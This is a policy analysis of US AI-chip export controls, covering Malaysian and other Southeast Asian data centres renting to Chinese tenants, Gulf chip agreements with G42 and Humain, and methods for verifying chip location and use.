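Singapore has long controlled exports of sensitive goods using lists that many countries have agreed on. In 2025 the government said it had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but that it expected companies to respect any that applied to them and would not tolerate deception. Its customs officers and police therefore act against false declarations, not against companies that openly rent out computing power.

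Singapore wants dependable access to the best chips in return. In 2025 Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said that Singapore was negotiating with Washington over this, and that December it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains. Eleven months later BIS put Singapore on the list of countries whose companies need licences, along with Malaysia and Thailand, so the government can reasonably ask what it has gained from cooperating.

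Indonesia does not have a comprehensive export control law like Singapore's or Malaysia's. It agreed to cooperate with the United States on export controls in a trade statement in July 2025, and Thailand made a similar promise that October. Most of the reported reaction to the new rule in those two countries has come from lenders and companies. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026), for instance, covers projects and their financing. Both governments will have to decide how thoroughly to check tenants' compliance with a rule that is not in their own laws.

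### The choice in numbers

A host government that tolerates breaches of the rule keeps the income from Chinese tenants but risks American penalties. Tolerance pays if

G > p × L

where G is the yearly income the country would lose if the tenants left, p is the chance that penalties are in force in a given year, and L is what they would cost in that year. The break-even chance is G divided by L. If the government thinks penalties are likelier than that, it should enforce the rule.

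Suppose Malaysia has 1,000 megawatts in operation, each earning the country $1.5 million a year from electricity, wages, rent and tax, or $1.5 billion in total. If 45% of that depends on Chinese tenants, losing them all would cost Malaysia about $675 million a year. If BIS also penalised Malaysia by refusing chips, and this halted an expansion that would have doubled the industry, the country would lose another $1.5 billion a year. The 45% is Garcia Herrero's lower limit for Malaysia, and the other assumptions are illustrative.

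| Situation | Yearly loss if Chinese tenants leave | Yearly loss under US penalties | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2026 | $675 million | None for lawful rentals | None |
| BIS refuses chips, nobody replaces the tenants | $675 million | $1.5 billion | 45% |
| American companies take half the empty space | $340 million | $1.5 billion | 23% |
| They also carry out half of the expansion despite the penalties | $340 million | $750 million | 45% |
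| The United States also restricts other Malaysian goods | $340 million | $2.9 billion | 12% |

Before the rule, Malaysia had no reason to turn away lawful customers. The threat to withhold chips gives it a reason only if it thinks a penalty is fairly likely.

The exemption for American companies has two opposing effects on Malaysia's incentive to enforce the rule. Because these companies can bring chips into Malaysia without a location-based licence, they could fill space that Chinese tenants leave, so Malaysia would lose less by enforcing the rule. But they could also keep building if BIS refused licences to Malaysian companies, which makes the penalty for not enforcing it milder. With these numbers the two effects cancel out. Whatever its effect on the government's decision, the exemption moves profits from Malaysian owners to American ones.

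BIS's threat of import restrictions matters more. Malaysia sold the United States about $43 billion of goods in 2024. If restrictions cut that by a tenth, and half the value of those goods was earned in Malaysia, the country would lose about $2.15 billion a year, more than three times what it earns from Chinese tenants in this example. A government that doubts BIS would carry out the threat can still be cautious, because a one-in-eight chance would be enough for the expected loss from tolerance to exceed the gain.

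Licences would make enforcement cheaper still. If BIS approved half the Chinese tenants who applied, Malaysia would keep the income from those tenants without risking anything. The model assumes the worst case, in which BIS approves none of them, but nobody yet knows how BIS will decide.

A provider can gain from breaking the rule. Renting 1,000 H100s to a disguised Shanghai firm for two years brings in about $35 million. If the provider turned the firm away, left the chips idle for three months and then rented them at 7% less, it would earn $28.5 million, or $6.5 million less. The maximum fine of about $70 million would deter a provider that expected more than a one-in-eleven chance of paying it, but BIS may be unable to collect. Malaysia's government has its own reason to police providers, because import restrictions would fall on the country's makers of furniture and rubber gloves rather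 than on the providers.

### What happened in the first weeks

Banks reacted before BIS released the rule. On 13 November, just after Jensen Huang lost his job over the Megaspeed scandal, banking executives said that about half of the financing for upcoming data centres in Malaysia had stopped, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The day after the release, shares in the Malaysian contractor MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35%, according to *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026).

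Lenders matter because the region's operators borrow from banks, while the big American cloud companies can pay for much of their construction from their own cash. Operators across Asia-Pacific have borrowed about US$49 billion since 2023, according to Bloomberg figures in The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* (2026). Several bankers told Bloomberg they had refused or suspended deals that relied on Chinese customers. Garcia Herrero's figure for Southeast Asia is $48 billion, of which the region's own banks lent 31%, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Singapore has few new sites of its own, so it is exposed to Johor's troubles through its banks.

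Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026) counts four loans in difficulty, worth $7.8 billion in total. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN gives details in *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026).

| Borrower | Loan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Lenders postponed their checks |
| Aolani | $480 million | Banks asked further questions |
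| Digital Halo | $372 million | One bank withdrew |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | A private credit fund withdrew |

Nobody had reported a cancelled loan by 29 November. Bridge accounts for 85% of the total, so the freeze is concentrated in one company. The American firm Bain Capital owns Bridge, but Garcia Herrero classes Bridge as linked to China because it depends on ByteDance. If Aolani wanted its loan for ByteDance's planned cluster, the money would cover only about a fifth of the $2.5 billion hardware bill, and it is unclear who would pay the rest. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data centre supplier, has suspended its plan to list shares in the United States.

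Banks have also begun to do some of BIS's work. Dina's *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (2026) reports that Citi and JPMorgan added terms on US export controls to Bridge's loan. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that lenders increasingly want proof of an export licence before a borrower can draw money to buy chips. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reports that by 7 December banks were delaying the sale of loan shares to other lenders because some borrowers might not get licences. A bank in Singapore or New York has far more to lose from American penalties than a small provider in Johor, and it can withhold the loan. This check is weakest where Chinese banks lend. Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion, 64% of one ByteDance loan that reportedly finances data centres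 in the region.

The supply of chips has also slowed. Nvidia has suspended shipments, and Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told Southeast Asian customers that they cannot deliver servers already on order. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. Some of that business is gone, but a licence could revive the rest, so the total is better read as the amount in doubt than as a loss.

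Other customers may take some of the capacity. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reports that data centres across Asia are offering American customers the computing power they had meant for Chinese ones. The source is the head of Liquid Compute, a start-up that would benefit from such sales because it wants to run a market for computing power. The start-up's index shows the rent for Nvidia's B300, a more powerful successor to the B200, falling from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. A year earlier it was $4.55. A 7% fall after such a large rise does not look like a collapse in demand, and new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. Owners of chips already running should find tenants, though perhaps at a discount. Owners of empty buildings face a greater risk because they have no chips to offer. The former project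 manager who spoke to Mustaffa thinks up to half of the capacity that Southeast Asian operators have signed up for "may not happen".

Some data centres will be barely affected. Those that serve social media and online shopping may fall under the exemption for recommender systems, and an operator can keep a Chinese tenant that uses fewer than 758 H100s. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more models at home and run finished ones abroad, which would suit small, scattered rentals. Chinese tenants cannot escape the rule on customers by moving a large cluster from Malaysia to a country where chip imports need no licence, because the rule applies there too. Lenders and operators are reviewing deals in Japan, and ByteDance's data centres in Finland may also be affected.

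Few companies seem likely to replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading Chinese chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100. Politics is another obstacle. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project based on Huawei's chips, days after BIS had warned that using them could break US rules. The government withdrew the announcement almost at once.

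Smuggling may be the more tempting alternative. Stan reports that a B300 server now costs up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market. At $7.19 per chip-hour, a server with eight chips earns about $500,000 a year if customers use it constantly. An owner in Johor who has lost a Chinese tenant could get more than six years' rent by selling the server to a smuggler. Malaysia's permit rule would then matter far more than it did before November.

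### Whose law applies in Johor

The sovereignty objection is that the United States is deciding whom a Malaysian company may serve in Malaysia. The customer is legal there, the provider pays Malaysian taxes, and no chip crosses a border. Yet BIS can cut off the provider, and can threaten Malaysia's other exports if the government does not help. Malaysia also has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with both the United States and China. In the first nine months of 2026, about RM60 billion of its approved investment came from American investors and about RM38 billion from Chinese ones.

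The United States answers that the chips remain subject to US law wherever they are. A seller may attach conditions to its goods, and a buyer who dislikes them need not buy. This is a fair argument for future shipments, although it would be stronger if buyers had a real alternative to Nvidia. It is weaker for chips that Malaysian companies installed before November 2026, when they could lawfully rent them to Chinese customers. BIS partly concedes this by threatening those companies with the loss of future supplies rather than immediate punishment.

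The United States can also point to diversion. SemiAnalysis, citing its own data, says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. An H100 and its share of the server need roughly 1.3 kilowatts, so that would be more than a million chips, well above Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Even if the true figure is much lower, some of those chips passed through the countries that now need licences.

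This justifies licences for shipments better than it justifies the rule on tenants, because tenants do not take chips to China. That rule also looks unfair from Malaysia's point of view, because a provider in Virginia can serve ByteDance without a licence. Host governments could accept strict limits more easily if the limits also applied to data centres in the United States.

Malaysia has not made this argument loudly. Johari described advanced chips as strategic assets and told companies to comply, but he has also asked the Americans for evidence. On 18 November he said Malaysia had received none showing that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips. "If they re-export, we want to know who," he said, asking for the shipping manifests. The Singapore police had already waited a long time for records from American agencies in the Megaspeed inquiry. If Washington wants host governments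 to find out who is behind the names on rental contracts, it will probably have to share more of what it knows.

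## How the Gulf states obtain chips by agreement

Exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia since October 2023, when neither country had many. The two governments have therefore had to negotiate for chips, whereas Malaysia and Singapore built their data centres before US licence requirements applied to them. The main beneficiaries of the negotiations are G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. None of the large Chinese rentals described above is in the Gulf, perhaps because licensing kept such tenants out or because the region had few chips to rent.

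### Licence delays and a break with Chinese suppliers

BIS extended its chip controls to the Gulf because it feared that chips would reach China through third countries. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that US officials were holding back large shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the risks.

G42 was a particular worry because it had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, and because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List, alleging links to China's military and intelligence services, which G42 denied. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had told the *Financial Times* a month earlier that the company was phasing out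 Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, and G42's investment fund soon sold its Chinese holdings.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. The companies signed an assurance agreement that they had worked out with the US and UAE governments. According to the *New York Times*, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The companies have not published the full agreement, so outsiders cannot tell which equipment it covers or who checks compliance. G42's case is still the clearest example of US chip controls changing a foreign company's choice of suppliers, and G42 made the change before it had received large numbers of chips.

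### The validated end user programme for data centres

Later that year BIS tried to turn such bargains into a standard procedure. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) opened the agency's validated end user programme to data centres in countries where advanced chips required an export licence, except those under an arms embargo. An approved data centre could receive chips and most other controlled equipment without a separate licence for each shipment.

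BIS involved the host government in the application. Before approving a company, US officials would consider whether the host government had given assurances about the safe use of the technology, and the government therefore had to approach the Commerce and State Departments itself. The company had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it, and describe any dealings with organisations on US blacklists. It also had to explain who could enter the building or log in, how much computing power each use required, and how it would keep forbidden suppliers' products out of its equipment.

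Approved companies had to accept inspections by US officials and send BIS reports twice a year listing their chips and customers and describing how they used the chips. BIS also gave examples of conditions it might impose, including a promise not to provide computing power "above prohibited thresholds" to entities or countries of concern. BIS was thus prepared to limit Chinese rentals in the Gulf by contract two years before it adopted a rule limiting them everywhere.

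Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule split the programme into worldwide and national versions. The large Gulf approvals since then have come by other routes. The 2024 text is still a useful benchmark because it publicly lists what BIS then thought it needed to know about a foreign data centre.

### The agreements of 2025

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the same week BIS announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to Hancock (2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*), it will be the largest facility of its kind outside the United States. The campus's first large project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate.

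The Commerce Department announced at the time that American companies would run the campus's data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. The UAE promised to align its security regulations more closely with those of the United States and to guard against diversion. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Reuters reported a preliminary plan for the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

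The two sides needed months to turn this into licences. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported the first licences, which were for American companies' projects and followed the UAE's first matching commitments. On 19 November 2025, while the Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington, the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips to each of G42 and Humain. (The GB300 is a late Blackwell model, more powerful than the B200.) The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish them.

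| Buyer or site | Announced | Approved or under way |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5,000 megawatts, of which Stargate UAE is 1,000 | First 200 megawatts expected in 2026 |
| G42 | Reportedly 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025; no published limit since July 2026 |
| Microsoft in the UAE | $15.2 billion of spending from 2023 to 2029 | Chips equal to 21,500 A100s by 2025, then licences for another 60,400 |
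| Humain | 600,000 Nvidia chips | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025; plan for about 27,000 chips from late 2026 |

The announced purchases are far larger than the approved ones. Humain declared its plan to buy 600,000 chips only hours before the department authorised less than 6% of that number. G42's 35,000 chips would need about 76 megawatts, well under half of the campus's first 200-megawatt phase, if they draw as much power per chip as the racks in INF Tech's Indonesian cluster and cooling adds 30%. As of 26 October 2026, G42 still "expected" to have that phase running within the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

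Public figures on actual deliveries are scarce. Microsoft is unusual in having disclosed both how many chips it had accumulated in the UAE and how many it had permission to ship. For G42 and Humain, only authorised maximums and construction plans are available, and these do not show how many chips are running.

In October 2026 Humain announced a more specific plan to install about 27,000 Nvidia chips with 84 megawatts of capacity, beginning in the last quarter of the year and expanding from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That is 60%, less than the 80% share that Reuters reported for American companies in the UAE. The plan allows 3.1 kilowatts per chip, nearly twice what INF Tech's racks draw per chip before cooling, which would fit a newer generation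 than Blackwell. If the chips are newer, the 2025 authorisation might not cover them, although 27,000 is within its numerical limit.

### From licences to a list of approved companies

The UAE's position improved sharply in July 2026. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS moved the country out of two groups it watches over chemical, biological and missile technology and into a group made up mainly of close allies. It kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempted a list of recipients:

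- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, a cloud provider.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi. Any other company can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Under the 2024 programme, the Defence and Energy Departments also took part in the review.

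G42 and Core42 lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" first or BIS decides otherwise. BIS did not define the term. Elsewhere in the chip rules, the test is where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so selling shares alone might not be enough. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that G42 was considering such a sale to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, it could also bring chips into Malaysia or Indonesia under the remote-access rule's exemption for American companies, an exemption no Malaysian provider has.

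The exemption covers the company rather than a particular project, so an exporter can ship to G42 at any of its addresses in the UAE. BIS set no maximum number of chips. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) describes G42 as free to buy the most advanced processors without limit. BIS expected the change to save only about 50 licence applications a year across all kinds of goods. G42 mainly gains certainty, because it no longer has to ask permission each time it expands.

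Political events help to explain the timing. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) notes that BIS cited the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. A *Wall Street Journal* report, summarised in ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), also linked the decision, which followed years of lobbying for the chips, to Emirati help in the war.

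Saudi Arabia has no such list. Morrison Foerster explains that the remote-access rule restored the older licence requirement for Saudi Arabia's country group. The rule did not give that group the exemption for American companies that applies in Southeast Asia. The three systems now differ as follows.

| Recipient of new chips | Malaysia | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American cloud company | No licence if the exporter reports | No licence for the eight on the list | Licence |
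| Local company | Licence | No licence for G42 and Core42 until April 2027; licence for the rest | Licence |
| Government agency | Licence | No licence | Licence |
| Any provider with a large cluster for a Chinese tenant | Licence | Licence | Licence |

The legal basis for the UAE licence requirement on the most powerful chips is not fully settled. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) points out that in July BIS based it on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which was still in the regulations. BIS abolished that worldwide requirement in November. It presented the new rule as an addition to existing licence requirements, so it presumably meant to keep the one for the UAE. But Emirati companies outside the list should check the amended regulation to see whether they need a licence.

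### What the agreements are known to require

The published terms cover some subjects well and others hardly at all.

| Subject | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Operation of the site | American companies are to run the Abu Dhabi data centres | Whether this covers G42's own chips |
| American share of capacity | 80% in the UAE, by press accounts; 50 of 84 megawatts in Humain's latest plan | Any binding minimum |
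| Physical and network security | G42 and Humain have to meet US requirements | The standards and who audits them |
| Customer screening | The remote-access rule applies | Any stricter limit on Chinese customers |
| Reporting | G42 and Humain had to report under the 2025 authorisations | The contents, and whether G42 still reports |
| Investment in the United States | The UAE has promised to match its own data centres | The schedule, how the two sides count it and the penalty for falling short |

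The most important unknown is whether G42 still has reporting duties. The 2025 authorisation came with such duties, but since July 2026 exporters have not needed an authorisation to supply the company. BIS may have kept the duties in a private letter or an agreement between the governments. The published exemption contains only names, an expiry date and a reminder that other controls still apply. Companies that joined the 2024 programme would have had to give BIS their customer lists twice a year, but the July text does not require this of G42.

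The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) repeats the UAE's promise of matching investment without giving an amount. At the construction costs Cape Fear Advisors uses, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would cost roughly $9 billion to $11 billion, and a full 5-gigawatt campus $215 billion to $285 billion. If the UAE builds the whole campus, matching it would be one of the largest foreign investments ever made in the United States. The promise would be much cheaper to keep if investment were counted loosely. BIS values the UAE's foreign direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, while official statistics put the total in the tens of billions, so the larger figure must include other kinds of holdings or pledges.

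### Chinese customers of a Gulf data centre

The July exemption does not free G42 from the remote-access rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated that approval does not override the controls on end uses and end users in part 744 of the EAR, and four months later it put the remote-access rule in that part. The rule covers data centres "wherever located". If G42 rents 1,000 H100s to a Shanghai company for language-model training, it needs a licence. So would Microsoft in Abu Dhabi, Humain in Riyadh or a provider in Johor. An exporter that knows about such a plan cannot rely on G42's place on the list to ship it the chips.

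Between July and November 2026, the exemption probably did not stop Gulf companies from renting chips to Chinese customers. It applied only if all "end users" of the chips were on the approved list, but since 2009 BIS had treated cloud customers as receiving a service, not goods, so a tenant was probably not an end user. None of the controls that Covington lists as remaining in July covered renting chips to a Chinese customer for ordinary commercial training. Unless a private undertaking prevented it, G42 could have rented chips to Alibaba that summer.

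The limit on rentals without a licence is now very small compared with the Gulf clusters. At most 333 B200s, or fewer GB300s, stay below it, so G42 could rent less than 1% of its 35,000 chips to Chinese companies without a licence. The 90-day deadline for providers already above the limit also applies in the Gulf.

Chip controls are harder to apply to the AI services that G42 plans to sell. Peng Xiao wants the UAE to export these services, and the Commerce Department advertised the campus in 2025 as close enough to serve nearly half the world's population. Many of those customers will pay to query a model running in Abu Dhabi without ever renting a chip. BIS covers "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power, which could include a Chinese company that buys answers on a huge scale. But BIS wrote its threshold for chips, so a provider would have to work out how many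 chips one customer uses in a service that thousands share at once.

BIS's warning to countries that tolerate evasion also poses a more specific threat to the UAE than to Malaysia. One listed penalty is a lower standing in the export control system, and the UAE gained its high standing only in July. The UAE could lose access to a wide range of military and space goods because of one carelessly run data centre.

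### Whether the bargain buys influence

Supporters argue that the United States gets more from these deals than it got from an open market. G42 gave up Huawei equipment and Chinese shareholdings, American companies will operate most of the capacity, and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected "inaccurate" commentary on the July change and said it would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His company benefits from the change, but the supporters' point about American operators is a good one. Oracle's staff in Abu Dhabi can see who logs in to their servers, and US prosecutors can charge Oracle if it lies. US officials had no comparable oversight of Aolani's site in Malaysia.

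The requirement that G42 become an American company could strengthen this further, because having its headquarters and assets in the United States would leave it as exposed to American penalties as Seagate was. But moving its headquarters would not necessarily change who controls it. G42's chairman also advises the UAE's president on national security, so if the UAE government vouched for G42's conduct, it would partly be vouching for its own.

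Supporters of these agreements also argue, as critics of the country caps did, that buyers refused American chips would turn to Huawei. The argument is strongest for a single prestigious project like G42's. If each of G42's 35,000 chips counts as a B200, together they equal about 87,500 H100s, a tenth of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the AI chips that Chinese companies have made. Beijing could have offered that many, but it could not have supplied the five-gigawatt campus. Filling the campus with Blackwell chips would take about 2.3 million of them, or 5.8 million H100-equivalents, six times ChinaTalk's estimate. The Huawei argument therefore supports a modest allocation but does little to justify the full plan.

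The same figure is the critics' best argument about concentration. A finished campus would hold twice the computing power that ChinaTalk thinks China can use from all sources, in a country with no mutual defence treaty with the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule would have prevented this by limiting how much computing power any company could place in a single middle-tier country. Its control on model weights would have covered the most advanced models that American companies run there. Limits on concentration and protection for those models now depend on unpublished security terms.

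The likelihood that the UAE would misuse the campus is a matter of judgement. It depends on American military protection and would need American engineers, software and spare parts to keep the machines useful, so seizing them would gain it a few years of computing power but lose it the alliance. Quiet misuse is a more realistic danger. An Emirati company could rent computing power to a Chinese one through an intermediary, or an insider could copy a model. Mattone reports that critics fear the new capacity will end up rented to Beijing. The remote-access rule requires a licence for the large cases, but it depends on what the provider knows about its customers, and G42's customer files are not public.

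War is a risk to data centres in the Gulf. In March 2026, soon after the strikes on Iran began, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Unlike diversion, a strike does not give the attacker any chips, but the owners could not quickly replace a gigawatt of computing capacity because the waits for new chips are long. American companies that had moved training or customers to Abu Dhabi would lose that capacity in the middle of a crisis. Spreading the same chips over several countries would reduce the damage but give BIS more sites to watch.

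The last objection concerns motive. MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July decision and called for Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify about it. The connection does not prove that anybody traded chips for money, but it makes secrecy more damaging, because the administration is asking the public to trust terms it negotiated with a business partner of the president's family.

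BIS could publish the number of chips delivered, the share that American companies control and whether Chinese tenants are banned. None of this would help an attacker. Supporters can answer that some secrecy is normal, since a published security plan would help a thief or a foreign intelligence service, but that only justifies withholding details such as floor plans and network diagrams.

These deals also depend on the people who made them. Jensen Huang had his own relationships with Gulf leaders, and after he resigned from Nvidia in November, Hancock asked two analysts what would happen to the Gulf deals. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thought they were safe because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment assumed that Nvidia would honour its existing contracts, but thought it would probably pay more attention to compliance and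 end-use checks and announce fewer new deals. Members of Congress are meanwhile trying to attach several chip-control bills to the annual defence act, although the executive branch decides on export licences.

The United States has the most leverage before chips ship, and in July 2026 it gave up much of that leverage over the UAE by ending shipment-by-shipment approval for G42. At the April 2027 deadline, BIS could still demand regular inventories and customer lists in return for renewal, as it planned in 2024 to do for every approved data centre. The United States has kept more leverage over Humain, which still needs a licence for each expansion.

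## What verification could make the controls credible

BIS gets most of its information about foreign data centres from the companies it regulates. If it asks G42 for inventories and customer lists in 2027, for example, G42 will write them itself. To check compliance with the remote-access rule independently, an outsider would have to establish where the chips are, how much computing power a customer gets, who the customer is and what it runs, and no single method establishes all four.

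| Fact | Best available method | What the method leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Timing a chip's replies to servers at known places, with inspections as a backup | Who is using the chips |
| How much computing power a customer gets | Audit of allocation and billing records, compared with the electricity meter | What the same customer rents elsewhere |
| Who the customer is | Audit of the provider's customer files | Front companies with convincing papers |
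| What the customer runs | Power and other readings from the chips, signed reports on the software | Whether a training job produces a language model or a recommender system |

Most public debate has been about location, although breaches of the rental rule concern the other three facts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, reviews ten methods that BIS or private companies could introduce within about a year. It was written before BIS released the November rule, so it treats checks on cloud customers mostly as a matter for the future.

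### Locating a chip by signal delay

Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret cryptographic key. To check a chip's location, a *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known place, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Another machine cannot answer for the chip without its key, and nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time.

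Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of a signal's round trip allows at most 100 km of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 km. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. Even if the chip's owner could send signals at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, 8 milliseconds would allow only 1,200 km.

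The errors all make the chip seem farther away than it is, because cables take detours, networks get congested and the chip needs time to sign. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away. A chip in Jakarta, about 900 km from Singapore, would fail the 8-millisecond test even if its owner were honest, so Indonesia would need its own landmark server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that a verifier can narrow down the area further by using replies to several landmarks.

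Location checks are easy for Johor and much harder near the Chinese border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need to receive a chip's reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in China. Ordinary delays could use up most of that time. According to Tang and Tran, early prototypes locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, so near borders regulators would have to choose between flagging innocent owners and missing diverted chips.

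Satellite positioning is more precise than delay checks but easier to falsify, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the first study to set out the delay method in detail for locating chips. Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could also distort delay measurements with unusual network routes or fast private lines. A private line can mislead only a verifier who assumes that signals travel at the lower speed typical of the public internet, because no signal can travel faster than light. It would be more serious if somebody broke into a landmark server or copied a chip's key, because a computer in Johor could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) doubts that the firmware protection on H100s is secure enough and suggests that a reliable system may need new chips.

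The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which draws on the same earlier study, puts setup and several years of maintenance at less than $1 million. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 30 AI servers.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the alternatives on four criteria: accuracy, security, whether an outsider can verify the method and whether a regulator can repeat it. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and delay checks met all four. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Inspections never found more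 diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. The result depends on the ranges the researchers chose, but small changes to those ranges are unlikely to reverse it because it held in every scenario. Feldgoise still sees inspections as a useful follow-up.

A delay check only works once a chip is installed and connected. Chips in a warehouse or on a ship cannot respond, and the Supermicro defendants allegedly moved their servers on to China before anyone installed them in Southeast Asia. If BIS required every chip to respond within, say, 60 days of delivery, it could detect dummy servers because they would not respond.

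The main limit of location checks on rented chips is that a chip in the right place can serve anyone. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would pass a location check. These checks can still help to enforce the remote-access rule indirectly by confirming how many chips a provider has at a site, which an auditor needs to know before trying to work out who uses them.

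### Nvidia's software and the bills in Congress

Nvidia already has part of the technology. In December 2025 it announced an opt-in service, now called Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring large numbers of its chips. The service is free and available to all Nvidia's data centre customers. An owner installs a small program on each server to report on the chips' health and show them grouped by site. Nvidia has published the program's source code, so owners can see what it collects.

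Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The service is voluntary, so smugglers won't install it. Many honest owners won't either, so Nvidia can't infer anything from a chip's absence. The signed checks that confirm a chip is genuine work only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, so owners of H100s and H200s get only the monitoring.

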